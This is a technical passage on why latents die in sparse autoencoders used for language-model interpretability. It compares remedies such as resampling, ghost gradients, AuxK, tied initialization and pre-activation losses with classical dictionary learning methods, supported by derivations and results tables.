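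Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* comes closest to such a comparison, though it wasn't designed as one. Nanda reinitialized dead latents with plain random weights, and about 60% of his latents ended up with ultralow density. In the Anthropic autoencoder he used for comparison, 4% of latents were dead and 7% had ultralow density. Bricken and colleagues' account predicts a gap in this direction, but the two training runs differed in other ways and Nanda was not sure of the cause.

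Bricken and colleagues also suggest that resampling "may be compatible with" the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network trains well because its random starting weights happen to include a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that could have learned the task by itself. Each reset would then give the autoencoder another ticket, and so another chance of finding a promising direction. This analogy explains why restarting a latent could help at all, but not why resampling beat random reinitialization, which provides just as many tickets. That result is easier to explain by the older reasoning behind K-SVD, that new columns should start where the dictionary represents the data poorly.

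Others adopted the procedure despite the thin evidence. The post *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* describes a public code library that followed Anthropic's "wacky scheme" for resampling. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* lists almost the same schedule, with checks at steps 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, but selects inputs in a slightly different way that uses less memory.

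Anthropic's *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* (Templeton, Batson and Henighan, February 2024) reported that most latents in very wide autoencoders still ended up in the ultralow-density cluster, which made it hard to scale to large numbers of features. In April 2024 Anthropic published a new training recipe in its Transformer Circuits Thread that dropped resampling, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training without it.

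## Do ghost gradients and AuxK have a classical ancestor?

Resampling changes dead latents only a few times in a run. Two methods from 2024, ghost gradients and AuxK, instead train them at every step, using an added loss term for how well the dead latents reconstruct the residual left by the live ones. Classical dictionary learning also found new atoms in the residual, but it inserted each one in a single step.

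### The ghost gradient algorithm

Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, or "ghost grads", in January 2024 as an improvement on resampling. They count a latent as dead if it has not fired in the last 2 million tokens. At every training step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Run the autoencoder as usual, and compute the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$ and the reconstruction loss.
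2. Run a second forward pass through the dead latents only, with an exponential function in place of ReLU.
3. Scale the output of this pass to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between the residual and the scaled output.
5. Multiply this error by whatever factor makes it equal to the reconstruction loss.
6. Add the result to the total loss.

Let $S$ be the set of dead latents, $p_j$ the pre-activation of latent $j$ and $d_j$ its decoder column. The steps amount to

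$$u = \sum_{j \in S} e^{p_j} d_j, \qquad \hat{r} = s\,u \ \text{ with } \ s = \frac{\|r\|}{2\|u\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\|r - \hat{r}\|^2$$

where $c$ is the factor from step 5. When computing gradients, the algorithm treats $s$ and $c$ as constants, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial p_j} = -2\,c\,s\,e^{p_j}\; d_j \cdot (r - \hat{r}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial d_j} = -2\,c\,s\,e^{p_j}\,(r - \hat{r})$$

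Gradient descent therefore turns the decoder column towards what is left of the residual. It also raises the latent's pre-activation on inputs where the column already matches that remainder, and lowers it on the others.

The exponential is positive and rising everywhere, so it gives a dead latent a gradient where ReLU gives none. For a latent with a pre-activation of $-0.014$, like the dead one in the earlier example, the exponential outputs 0.99, and for one at $-5$ it still outputs 0.007.

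Treating $s$ as a constant also matters, because the algorithm always rescales the output to half the residual's length. If the gradient accounted for this, raising all the dead latents together would appear to change nothing. With $s$ held constant, higher pre-activations count as a longer output.

Jermyn and Templeton chose an output shorter than the residual so that the loss would tend to reward a longer one, and so raise the pre-activations until latents fire again. The algebra supports this only for some directions. If all the dead pre-activations rise together, the ghost loss changes at the rate

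$$-\,c\,\|r\|^2\left(\cos\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the output and the residual. The loss falls only if the angle is below 60 degrees. With an output as long as the residual, the condition would be $\cos\theta > 1$, and no angle would satisfy it. Halving the length therefore makes revival possible, but dead latents with random columns start out nearly perpendicular to the residual. The ghost loss should at first push them further down on average, until their columns have turned.

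### Is it worth twice the compute?

The second pass roughly doubles the compute needed to train the autoencoder. Jermyn and Templeton defend this by pointing out that more than half the latents in a very large autoencoder can be dead even with resampling. If half are dead, a resampled autoencoder needs twice as many latents to get the same number of live ones, so the two methods use about the same compute. If more than half are dead, a smaller autoencoder with ghost gradients uses less, as long as it keeps nearly all its latents alive.

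They report that it does, leaving very few dead latents and often none. They also report that autoencoders trained this way did as well as or better than resampled ones with the same number of live latents. They give no figures for either claim and ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

### The bug that improved training

A month later, Tom Conerly of Anthropic disclosed a bug in the company's implementation. For the first part of each run, the code marked every latent as dead, so the ghost loss trained the whole dictionary. Fixing the bug made the results worse, as measured by reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty. This measure excluded the ghost loss, so the buggy version did not score better just by lowering that term.

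Conerly also qualified the original claims about ghost gradients, which had greatly improved autoencoders for one-layer language models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger models. He wrote that the team did not understand well when or why the method helped.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tested ghost gradients more widely, on language models ranging from the single-layer GELU-1L to Pythia-2.8B. The team replaced a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance remained at each level of sparsity. Ghost gradients kept latents alive and did better than training with no remedy. They typically did worse than resampling, though, so keeping a latent alive evidently does not guarantee that it learns a useful direction.

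### Why a few dead latents got very large gradients

The DeepMind team differentiated the ghost loss and found that the fewer dead latents there were, the larger the gradient each one received.

The scaling in step 3 causes this. Suppose $N$ latents are dead and all have the same pre-activation $p$. The factor that multiplies each latent's gradient is then

$$s\,e^{p} = \frac{\|r\|}{2\,\big\|\sum_{j \in S} d_j\big\|}$$

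The pre-activation cancels, and only the length of the summed columns remains. If the $N$ unit-length columns all point the same way, their sum has length $N$, and each latent's gradient is proportional to $1/N$. If they point in random directions, the sum has a typical length of $\sqrt{N}$, and the gradient is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. In both cases the dead latents together have to produce an output of fixed length, so if only one latent is dead, it has to produce all of that output.

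The team saw no reason why the gradient a dead latent needs should depend on how many others are dead, so it multiplied the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead. The table shows the effect on each dead latent's gradient in a dictionary of 10,000 latents, relative to the original gradient when only one latent is dead.

| Dead latents | Original loss, same direction | Original loss, random directions | With the fix, same direction | With the fix, random directions |
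|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The correction is exact when the dead columns all point the same way, which corresponds to the inverse proportion the team described. For random columns it overcorrects, and the gradient shrinks as latents revive. The team expected there to be more principled ways to get the right scaling.

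Even so, the fix consistently improved results and made ghost gradients competitive with resampling. Results were similar up to Pythia-2.8B. Resampling did comparatively better on the activations inside MLP layers, and the corrected ghost gradients on the outputs of those layers. Resampling remained the team's default.

The scaling could also explain why Anthropic's bug helped. Marking every latent as dead sets $N$ to its maximum, which shrinks the gradient each latent receives. DeepMind's experiments support this. With the original loss, results improved steadily as the team lengthened the initial period in which all latents counted as dead, from zero to 100,000 steps (about 410 million activation vectors). With the corrected loss, the length of that period made little difference.

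Another experiment removed the factor $c$ from step 5, again with little effect. This is unsurprising if the algorithm measures both errors on the same input, because the factor is then

$$c = \frac{\|r\|^2}{\|r - \hat{r}\|^2} = \frac{1}{1.25 - \cos\theta}$$

For an output perpendicular to the residual, this is 0.8, so leaving it out barely changes the gradient.

The Adam optimizer complicates the DeepMind explanation. A latent that stays dead gets its only gradient from the ghost loss, and Adam divides out the size of gradients, so a constant factor on that loss should cancel. The factor can still matter when a latent dies or revives, because Adam's running averages then come from gradients of a different size. A newly dead latent that receives a huge ghost gradient takes an oversized step. After the latent revives, the running averages still include its ghost gradients, which makes its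 ordinary updates too small for roughly a thousand steps, though the effect fades over that time. The fix may have helped by making these transitions gentler, but the experiments do not isolate this effect.

In March 2024, Anthropic reported that bug fixes and other changes to its training process had lowered its training losses, and that several of its earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. Its January and February notes now refer readers to that update for its changed view of ghost gradients, which it had given up on within about two months of proposing them.

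### How AuxK works

Gao and colleagues kept the idea of training dead latents on the residual but dropped most of the machinery. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, which they describe as similar to ghost gradients, takes the residual $e = x - \hat{x}$ and reconstructs it from a limited number of dead latents:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

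Here $z_{\text{dead}}$ holds the activations of the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest pre-activations on that input, and zeros everywhere else. Usually $k_{\text{aux}} = 512$, $\alpha = 1/32$, and a latent counts as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues choose $k_{\text{aux}}$ as a power of two close to half the width of the model's activations. They normalize the auxiliary error separately for each token because its scale changes during training.

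AuxK adds only about 10% to training compute. The encoder's forward pass, which computes a pre-activation for every latent, takes the most compute in a large TopK autoencoder. These pre-activations are already computed for the main loss, so AuxK can reuse them. Its additional decoding and backward steps involve only a few hundred latents per input. By the break-even calculation above, a 10% overhead is worthwhile if more than about 9% of latents would otherwise be dead, compared with 50% for ghost gradients.

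AuxK has no exponential, so it is less obvious how it trains a latent with a negative pre-activation. It often doesn't need to, because a latent can be dead under TopK simply because it ranks too low, in which case it already has an output to train. Gao and colleagues' encoder also has no separate bias for each latent, so a latent's pre-activation can be negative on every input only if all the data, after subtracting $b_{\text{pre}}$, lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Simon and colleagues' work suggests that this is mainly a risk when the data have a large mean that $b_{\text{pre}}$ has not yet learned.

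AuxK may not revive a latent whose pre-activation is below zero on every input. Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU after TopK in their code to keep activations nonnegative. If the auxiliary pass does the same, such a latent contributes nothing to $\hat{e}$ and gets no gradient. Ghost gradients would still reach it, as would the later pre-activation loss, which acts directly on dead latents' pre-activations.

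AuxK also restores some competition by selecting only 512 dead latents for each input. Under ghost gradients, every dead latent fires on every input, so every residual trains all of them at once. This resembles leaky learning, although the exponential gives latents with higher pre-activations a larger share of the update. With AuxK, different residuals can train different dead latents, much as different inputs train different live ones.

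Gao and colleagues found that training is not very sensitive to $k_{\text{aux}}$ or $\alpha$. The insensitivity to $\alpha$ is probably due to Adam again, because $\alpha$ multiplies a dead latent's only gradient by a constant, which Adam mostly divides out.

The residual depends on the live latents, so the auxiliary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ could also train them to leave errors that are easy for dead latents to fit. *SynthSAEBench* prevents this by treating the residual as a constant in the auxiliary loss, so that the loss's gradient reaches only the dead latents.

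### How well does AuxK work?

Gao and colleagues report that AuxK, combined with tied initialization, leaves almost no dead latents by the end of training, though 7% were still dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents. They also did not see the separate ultralow-density cluster that Bricken and colleagues had found in the distribution of firing frequencies.

However, resampling could produce similarly few dead latents in dictionaries of that size. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small and resampled their dead latents four times per run. Those autoencoders generally had as few dead latents as the TopK ones with AuxK, or fewer. This comparison can't show which remedy works better, because the activation function differed too.

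Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested this more directly by training the same kind of autoencoder with and without AuxK. They work at the health technology company Doctolib and use SAEs to explain how a search system finds medical documents. Their autoencoders decompose text embeddings, each a single vector representing a whole passage or query. The training loss combines reconstruction with a term that pushes a query and its relevant documents toward similar codes.

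The dictionary for Google's Gemini embeddings had 9,216 latents. A latent counted as dead if it never fired on the training queries or the training corpus, part of a collection of 244,600 passages. The numbers are averages over three random seeds.

| Active latents per input | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 (14%) | 184 (2.0%) |
| 256 | 374 (4%) | Not tested |

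Without AuxK, the number of dead latents fell steeply as $k$, the number of latents active on each input, increased. This is consistent with Makhzani and Frey's concern about small $k$. AuxK removed most of the remaining dead latents, though the confidence intervals are wide because so few seeds were run (38 ± 116 for the best result).

The revived latents did not improve the search. On new queries for the training corpus, results were ranked about as well with AuxK as without it. Bouchacourt and Brison also made ten comparisons on five other medical collections. Seven showed no clear difference, and three favored the autoencoder with more dead latents. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1 on a 100-point ranking score.

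A possible reason is that a dictionary with more live latents fits the training corpus too closely. Reviving 2,700 latents effectively widens the dictionary, and in the same study wider dictionaries often did worse on unfamiliar collections. With a different embedding model and 128 active latents, the score on one collection fell from 71.8 with 3,072 latents to 64.5 with 21,504. This explanation is uncertain, though, because tripling the width made little difference in most of the reported comparisons on the Gemini embeddings.

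The result is a reason not to judge quality by the death rate, but it may not apply to autoencoders trained on language model activations. These train on billions of vectors, which leaves much less room for overfitting, and they are usually meant to find features rather than to rank documents.

*SynthSAEBench* tests AuxK on artificial data made from 16,384 known features. Its autoencoders have 4,096 latents and train on 200 million samples. It multiplies the auxiliary loss by

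$$\min\!\left(\frac{\text{number of dead latents}}{k_{\text{aux}}},\, 1\right)$$

so the loss fades when few latents are dead. This is the same idea as DeepMind's correction to ghost gradients, with a fixed number of latents in place of the dictionary size.

Latents still died when few could be active. The benchmark tried averages of 15 to 45 active latents per input, and deaths rose at 15 in two designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. BatchTopK sets the average number of active latents over a whole batch, so some inputs can use more than others. The problem was worse in Matryoshka autoencoders, which divide the dictionary into nested groups and train each group to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it.

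The choice of residual matters in the Matryoshka case. The smallest group, with only 128 latents, leaves a much larger error than the full dictionary. Ordinary AuxK trains a dead latent in that group on the full dictionary's error instead of the error left by its own group. *SynthSAEBench* introduces a version that computes a separate residual for each group. This change reduced the number of dead latents and improved the autoencoder, especially with few active latents, but some latents still died.

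The latents that remained dead still fired occasionally, and the rule for switching AuxK on may have kept them in that state. A single firing, even a useless one, resets a latent's counter, so AuxK does not act on the latent until it has been silent for another full window.

Another possible cause is that AuxK trains latents to fit the residual, which does not always make them rank high enough to fire. Suppose only one latent can be active and all decoder columns have length 1. The live latent ideally fires at the length of the reconstruction, $\|\hat{x}\|$, while a dead latent that reproduces the residual perfectly would fire at $\|e\|$. Whenever the live latent explains more than half of the input's squared length, $\|\hat{x}\|$ is larger and the dead latent stays dead.

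To return to normal use, a dead latent only has to fire more strongly than the weakest active one, which is easier when more latents are active. But AuxK also spreads the residual over many dead latents. If 512 of them with perpendicular columns shared it equally, each would fire at only about 1/23 of the residual's length. Some have to take a much larger share before they can return.

AuxK has stayed in use despite these limits. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted it to cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer of a language model and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. On Qwen3-8B, three TopK designs with AuxK finished training with about 3% of latents dead.

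In a fourth design, 41% of latents were dead. This design used a different auxiliary loss and JumpReLU, an activation function that keeps a latent at zero until its pre-activation passes a learned threshold. The comparison does not isolate the effect of AuxK, because the activation function and the method of controlling sparsity also changed. Zhuo and colleagues found that many JumpReLU latents died if the sparsity penalty took effect too quickly.

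### The older ways of fitting the residual

The ordinary atom update in K-SVD fits an atom's direction to the error on the inputs that use it. An unused atom has no such inputs, so K-SVD replaces it with a copy of a data vector and uses the residuals only to choose which one. If K-SVD instead applied the update to an unused atom over the whole dataset, the new atom would be the leading singular vector of all the residuals, the direction that accounts for the most squared length.

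Pali and Schnass's method of learning replacement atoms is much closer to AuxK. If the columns of $R$ are the residuals of many inputs, AuxK tries to solve

$$\min \|R - D_S Z_S\|^2$$

where $D_S$ contains the decoder columns of the dead latents and $Z_S$ their activations. This is the dictionary learning problem with residuals as the data, and Pali and Schnass solve the same kind of problem to find their candidates.

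| | Pali and Schnass's candidates | Ghost gradients | AuxK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the spare directions fit | Residuals | Residuals | Residuals |
| Directions used for each residual | One | Every dead latent | Up to 512 dead latents |
| Where they learn | Outside the dictionary | In the dead latents | In the dead latents |
| When they come into use | When a candidate replaces an atom | When the latent fires again | When the latent ranks in the top $k$ again |
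| What training changes | The direction | Decoder column, encoder row and bias | Decoder column and encoder row |

The objective of both SAE methods therefore has a clear classical ancestor, but their mechanism is closer to neural network precedents such as leaky learning and load-balancing losses for experts, which also apply a small corrective signal throughout training.

### What a continuous gradient adds

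The main addition is that the gradient trains the encoder. While a dead latent's output is still small, AuxK changes its column and encoder row roughly as follows, where the sums run over the inputs $x_i$ on which the auxiliary pass selects it and $z_{ij}$ is its activation on $x_i$:

$$\Delta d_j \propto \sum_i z_{ij}\, e_i, \qquad \Delta w_j \propto \sum_i (d_j \cdot e_i)\,(x_i - b_{\text{pre}})$$

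The decoder column moves towards the residuals of the inputs on which the latent is active. The encoder row moves towards inputs whose residuals match the column. Repeating the two updates leads to a direction in the residual that the latent can predict from the input.

The singular value decomposition instead finds the direction that explains the largest share of the residual, whether or not the input indicates when to use it. This is enough for K-SVD because its pursuit step searches for where to use each atom. An SAE latent gains little from such a direction if its encoder row cannot detect it. Resampling points the encoder row along the new decoder column, which is a reasonable guess but does not account for the other latents.

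A gradient also averages over millions of tokens, so a single outlier has little effect on it. Pali and Schnass's candidates share this advantage over copying the worst-represented vector.

Dead latents can also learn without affecting the autoencoder's reconstruction until they fire in the main pass. By then they have had some training on what the other latents fail to reconstruct, so the loss should not spike as it does after resampling.

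AuxK is slower than the singular value decomposition, as the example with two latents shows. The data are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and latent 1 leaves the residuals $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$. The singular value decomposition of these residuals gives the direction $(0.71,-0.71)$ in one step. Latent 2 has the column $(0.71, 0.71)$ and is dead because TopK never selects it, but it would otherwise fire at 0.1 on both inputs. Under AuxK, the two residuals pull its column in opposite directions and these pulls cancel, so the column does not turn.

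Real data are never this symmetric. If latent 2's encoder row is $(0.12, 0.08)$ instead of $(0.1, 0.1)$, the first residual has more effect on the decoder column than the second. One step of plain gradient descent with step size 0.1, leaving out the weight of 1/32, then turns the column about a sixth of a degree towards $(0.71,-0.71)$. Once the column has turned, training also pushes the encoder towards $(1,0)$, and the imbalance eventually grows. Pali and Schnass rely on the same kind of growth to separate two atoms after a replacement, but their candidate starts close to the right direction, while the dead latent must first turn through 90 degrees.

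Ghost gradients and AuxK also do only part of what residual fitting did in the older work. Pali and Schnass's candidates replaced near-duplicates, but the SAE methods never act on a duplicate, because both copies keep firing and neither counts as dead.

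## Can dead latents be prevented instead of revived?

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, yet fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. The researchers initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, raised the sparsity penalty gradually from zero, and lowered the learning rate towards the end. They had not tested every change separately, so the argument for each one relies mostly on how the gradients work and on later experiments.

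### Tied initialization and penalty warm-up

With tied initialization, each latent's encoder row starts in the same direction as its random decoder column, and the two then train separately. Classical dictionary learning doesn't need this step because each atom has only one vector.

As derived earlier, a firing latent grows stronger only if its decoder column matches the residual well enough to outweigh the penalty. Anthropic's penalty also counts the column's length, so if $u_j$ is the column scaled to length 1, the condition is

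$$u_j \cdot r > \lambda/2$$

While the reconstruction is still small, the residual $r$ is close to the input $x$. A tied latent fires only when $u_j \cdot x$ is positive, so a stronger activation would reduce the error on every input where it fires. An untied latent fires on inputs that match its encoder row, but its decoder column is unrelated to that row, so a stronger activation would reduce the error on only half of those inputs.

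Anthropic scales the data so that inputs of width $n$ have an average length of $\sqrt{n}$. The inner product $u_j \cdot x$ then has a standard deviation of about 1 for a random direction $u_j$. If these inner products are roughly Gaussian, the share of a latent's firings that strengthen it is as follows.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Tied start | Independent start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 31% |
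| 2.5 | 21% | 11% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

At Anthropic's default of $\lambda = 5$, almost 99% of a latent's firings would weaken it at the start of training, even if it is tied. Raising $\lambda$ from zero over the first 5% of steps gives latents time to learn useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength. TopK has no penalty, so the top row of the table applies to it throughout training. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that tied initialization substantially lowered the reconstruction error of TopK autoencoders.

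Optimization researchers call this kind of schedule continuation, which means solving an easy version of the problem first and gradually making it harder. Mairal and colleagues had suggested it for the L1 penalty in dictionary learning, and Makhzani and Frey did the equivalent by lowering $k$. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, still combines tied initialization with a warm-up over the first 50,000 steps. Gao and colleagues also replaced resampling with a 5% warm-up in their ReLU autoencoders for GPT-4, and they report that their ReLU baselines generally had few dead latents.

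Tied initialization can backfire in a very wide dictionary. If $m$ random columns have length $c$ and half the latents fire, their combined output averages

$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{m\,c^2}{2n}\,x$$

With $n = 4{,}096$ and decoder vectors of length $c = 0.1$, which Anthropic considered reasonable in most cases, the initial output matches the input at about 800,000 latents and overshoots it in wider dictionaries. The residual then points opposite to the input, and gradient descent weakens all the firing latents together. Anthropic noticed that the initial reconstruction loss grew with $m$ and warned that this might cause trouble for large dictionaries. Its January 2025 recipe initializes the encoder to $n/m$ times the transposed decoder, which cancels the growth.

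### Lowering the learning rate

Anthropic's April recipe lowers the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of training. Smaller updates are less likely to push a latent below zero on every input. Gao and colleagues noticed fewer dead latents when they decayed the learning rate of autoencoders trained to reach the lowest error for a given compute budget. They call this anecdotal, and the decay schedules they tried did not consistently reduce the number of tokens needed to converge.

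### Starting from the data

Dictionary learning often starts with atoms copied from training vectors, as Mairal and colleagues suggest. Each atom is then likely to have some inputs that use it from the start. Tied initialization lacks this advantage because its directions are random.

SAE trainers more often use only the center of the data, initializing $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the mean or the geometric median. This removes the constant offset that can keep latents inactive from the first step. Simon and colleagues found that centering reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On a layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without centering, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centering. AuxK was less effective than centering because it gives no gradient to latents whose pre-activations are below zero.

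The revived capacity was useful there. A centered autoencoder with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 captured 73. On GPT-2, where the mean is small relative to the spread of the data, centering changed little.

Centering still helps when the data occupy only a few dimensions, but many latents can remain dead. For this case, Wang and colleagues developed a method that starts latents in the directions where the data vary most. Simon and colleagues say it works well when the collapse into few dimensions is moderate, but they are less sure about extreme cases. Rescaling the data so that all principal components had equal variance left no latents dead in any of the low-dimensional layers they tested.

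Starting directions can also come from a trained network. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They initialized each encoder row to the input direction of a neuron in that layer, plus 10% noise. This significantly reduced the number of dead latents in transcoders with few active latents per input.

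McDougall and colleagues initialize autoencoders that span several layers with latents they have already trained on single layers, mainly to save compute. Simply joining the single-layer dictionaries produced redundant latents for the same concept, so they now skip any latent that closely matches one already chosen. K-SVD's rule against near-duplicate atoms deals with the same problem.

### A starting bias for every latent

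Anthropic's January 2025 recipe uses JumpReLU, with a learned threshold $\theta_j$ for each latent $j$. Before training, the researchers run a sample of the data through the encoder and choose each bias so that each of the $m$ latents fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs. If $q_j$ is the value that $w_j \cdot x$ exceeds on that fraction of inputs, the bias is

$$b_j = \theta_j - q_j$$

For example, suppose $w_j \cdot x$ is Gaussian with mean $-6$ and standard deviation 1, because the encoder row points against the mean of the data. With a threshold of 0.1 and no bias, the latent would fire about once in two billion inputs. In a dictionary of about a million latents, the rule sets its bias to 3.8, so it fires on 1% of inputs. Simon and colleagues point out that setting the bias this way implicitly accounts for the mean, even though Anthropic starts the decoder bias at zero.

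At the start of training, about 10,000 latents fire on each input, far more than in a trained autoencoder. In a dictionary of 34 million latents, the average latent then fires about ten times in a batch of 32,768 inputs. If only 300 latents fired per input, it would fire once every three or four batches. The sparsity penalty rises from zero throughout training, so the code becomes sparse gradually.

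DeSieno's conscience mechanism also made all units win equally often, but throughout training. Anthropic's rule sets only the starting point, so latents for rare topics can come to fire rarely later. The researchers consider this initialization important for avoiding dead latents, but they give no numbers and had not extensively tested all their choices.

### The pre-activation loss

The same recipe adds a small loss for latents that do not fire. With $p_j$ as the pre-activation and $d_j$ as the decoder column, it is

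$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_j \max(\theta_j - p_j,\ 0)\,\|d_j\|$$

Anthropic's printed formula uses the latent's output where this one has $p_j$. A silent latent's output is zero whatever its pre-activation, so the printed formula would give its encoder no direct gradient. The name "pre-act loss" suggests that Anthropic meant the pre-activation, and Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe their version as a pre-activation penalty.

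When latent $j$ is silent on an input $x$, the loss gives these gradients:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_P}{\partial b_j} = -\lambda_P\|d_j\|, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_P}{\partial w_j} = -\lambda_P\|d_j\|\,x$$

The reconstruction loss and the sparsity penalty both have zero gradient for a latent far below its threshold. The new loss raises the bias by the same amount however far below the threshold the latent is. Adam largely divides out the gradient's size, so each step raises the bias by about the learning rate, which is 0.0002 by default at Anthropic. If the dead latent from the earlier example, at $-0.014$, had a threshold of 0.1, the change in bias alone would lift it over the threshold in about 570 steps.

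The coefficient must be tiny because the pre-activation loss acts on every input where a latent does not fire. Anthropic uses $\lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}$. The sparsity penalty acts only when the latent fires, and at full strength it pushes the activation down with a slope of up to 80 in the same units. At that slope, the two forces balance for a latent that fires about once in 27 million inputs, so the pre-activation loss has little effect on latents in regular use.

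Unlike AuxK, this loss doesn't depend on what the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Over many inputs, it moves the encoder row of every dead latent towards the mean of the data. DeSieno made the same objection to leaky learning. A latent learns something specific only once it fires and the reconstruction loss starts training it. The closest older method is one that Rumelhart and Zipser tried, in which a unit's threshold fell whenever it lost.

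The loss also falls if the decoder column gets shorter. If the gradient flows through $\|d_j\|$, Adam could shrink a dead latent's column almost to nothing in about 100 steps at width 2,560, before the bias had risen far enough for the latent to fire. Starting every latent with a bias that makes it fire should reduce this risk. Anthropic's researchers call the loss "extremely helpful" against dead latents but again publish no comparison.

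### OpenAI's ablation

Gao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of prevention and revival. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with 2 million latents and 32 active per input, using different combinations of measures against dead latents. Without any of these measures, up to 90% of latents died. They attribute most of the reduction in dead latents to AuxK and tied initialization together. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell.

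AuxK and tied initialization should work well together, because AuxK trains a dead latent to respond to inputs whose residuals match its decoder column, and after tied initialization the latent's encoder row already points in roughly the right direction. Another part of the initialization, scaling the encoder so that reconstructions had the same length as the inputs, left the error unchanged or slightly increased it.

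Simon and colleagues also used GPT-2 and found almost no dead latents in a dictionary of 8,192. A large mean therefore can't explain the 90%. The more likely cause is the much wider dictionary, with fewer active latents per input. The ablation did not cover penalty warm-up, because TopK has no penalty.

### Dead latents by dictionary size

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the April recipe to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models, and many latents still died in the larger dictionaries. The recipe had seemed to fix this problem, which Anthropic had reported in very large autoencoders in January 2024.

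| Source | Latents | Measures | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2024 | "Very large" | Resampling | Over 50% |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Up to single-digit millions | Tied start, penalty warm-up, learning-rate decay | Under 1% |
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | 1.0 million | April recipe | 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | 4.2 million | April recipe | 35% |
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | 33.6 million | April recipe | 65% |
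| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | 2 million | None | Up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | 16 million | Tied start and AuxK | 7% |

With 65% of its latents dead, the largest dictionary has about 12 million alive. That is 11 times as many live latents as the smallest dictionary has, although the largest has 32 times as many latents in total.

The April and May results are hard to reconcile, since 4.2 million falls within the single-digit millions and both tests used 10 million tokens. The April note does not specify which dictionary sizes the 1% covers. Its published results come from dictionaries of 131,072 latents on one- and four-layer models, so the 1% figure may not apply to its largest dictionaries.

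The share of live latents also varies widely across more recent dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted live latents in public transcoders at one layer, two-thirds of the way through each model. They found that 63% to 81% of latents were alive in Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with 262,000 latents, and 85% to 99% in Qwen 3 transcoders with 164,000. Two of the Gemma models had two versions of the transcoder, and in both cases the version with more active latents per input had more live latents. Two cross-layer transcoders with at most 32,000 latents per layer had almost no dead latents.

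They also trained their own transcoders on Gemma 3 4B with two sets of training code. One follows much of Anthropic's January 2025 recipe for JumpReLU, including the pre-activation loss, but with a coefficient ten times larger. The table shows how many latents fired at least once in about 200,000 tokens.

| Latents | TopK, own code | JumpReLU | TopK, JumpReLU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262,000 | 259,000 | 202,000 | 83,000 |
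| 524,000 | Not reported | 263,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 895,000 | 262,000 | 111,000 |

With JumpReLU, doubling the dictionary from 524,000 latents to a million added no live ones, so the pre-activation loss did not prevent large numbers of latents from dying here. The sample is short enough to miss some latents that rarely activate. But at a million latents, one TopK version still has eight times as many live latents as the other, and the activation rule can't explain that gap because both versions allow 64 active latents per input.

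### Why do the results differ so much?

Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the encoder's initial scale explains the difference in dead latents. In the codebase with more dead latents, encoder rows start shorter in wider dictionaries, with a length of about 0.1 for 262,000 latents and 0.05 for a million. In the other, they always start at about 0.58. The codebases also differ in other ways, including a gradual reduction of $k$ in the one with fewer dead latents, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The overshoot calculated above raises a similar concern about the 34-million-latent dictionary. At width 4,096, even the shortest decoder columns in Anthropic's suggested range would give an initial reconstruction about ten times too long.

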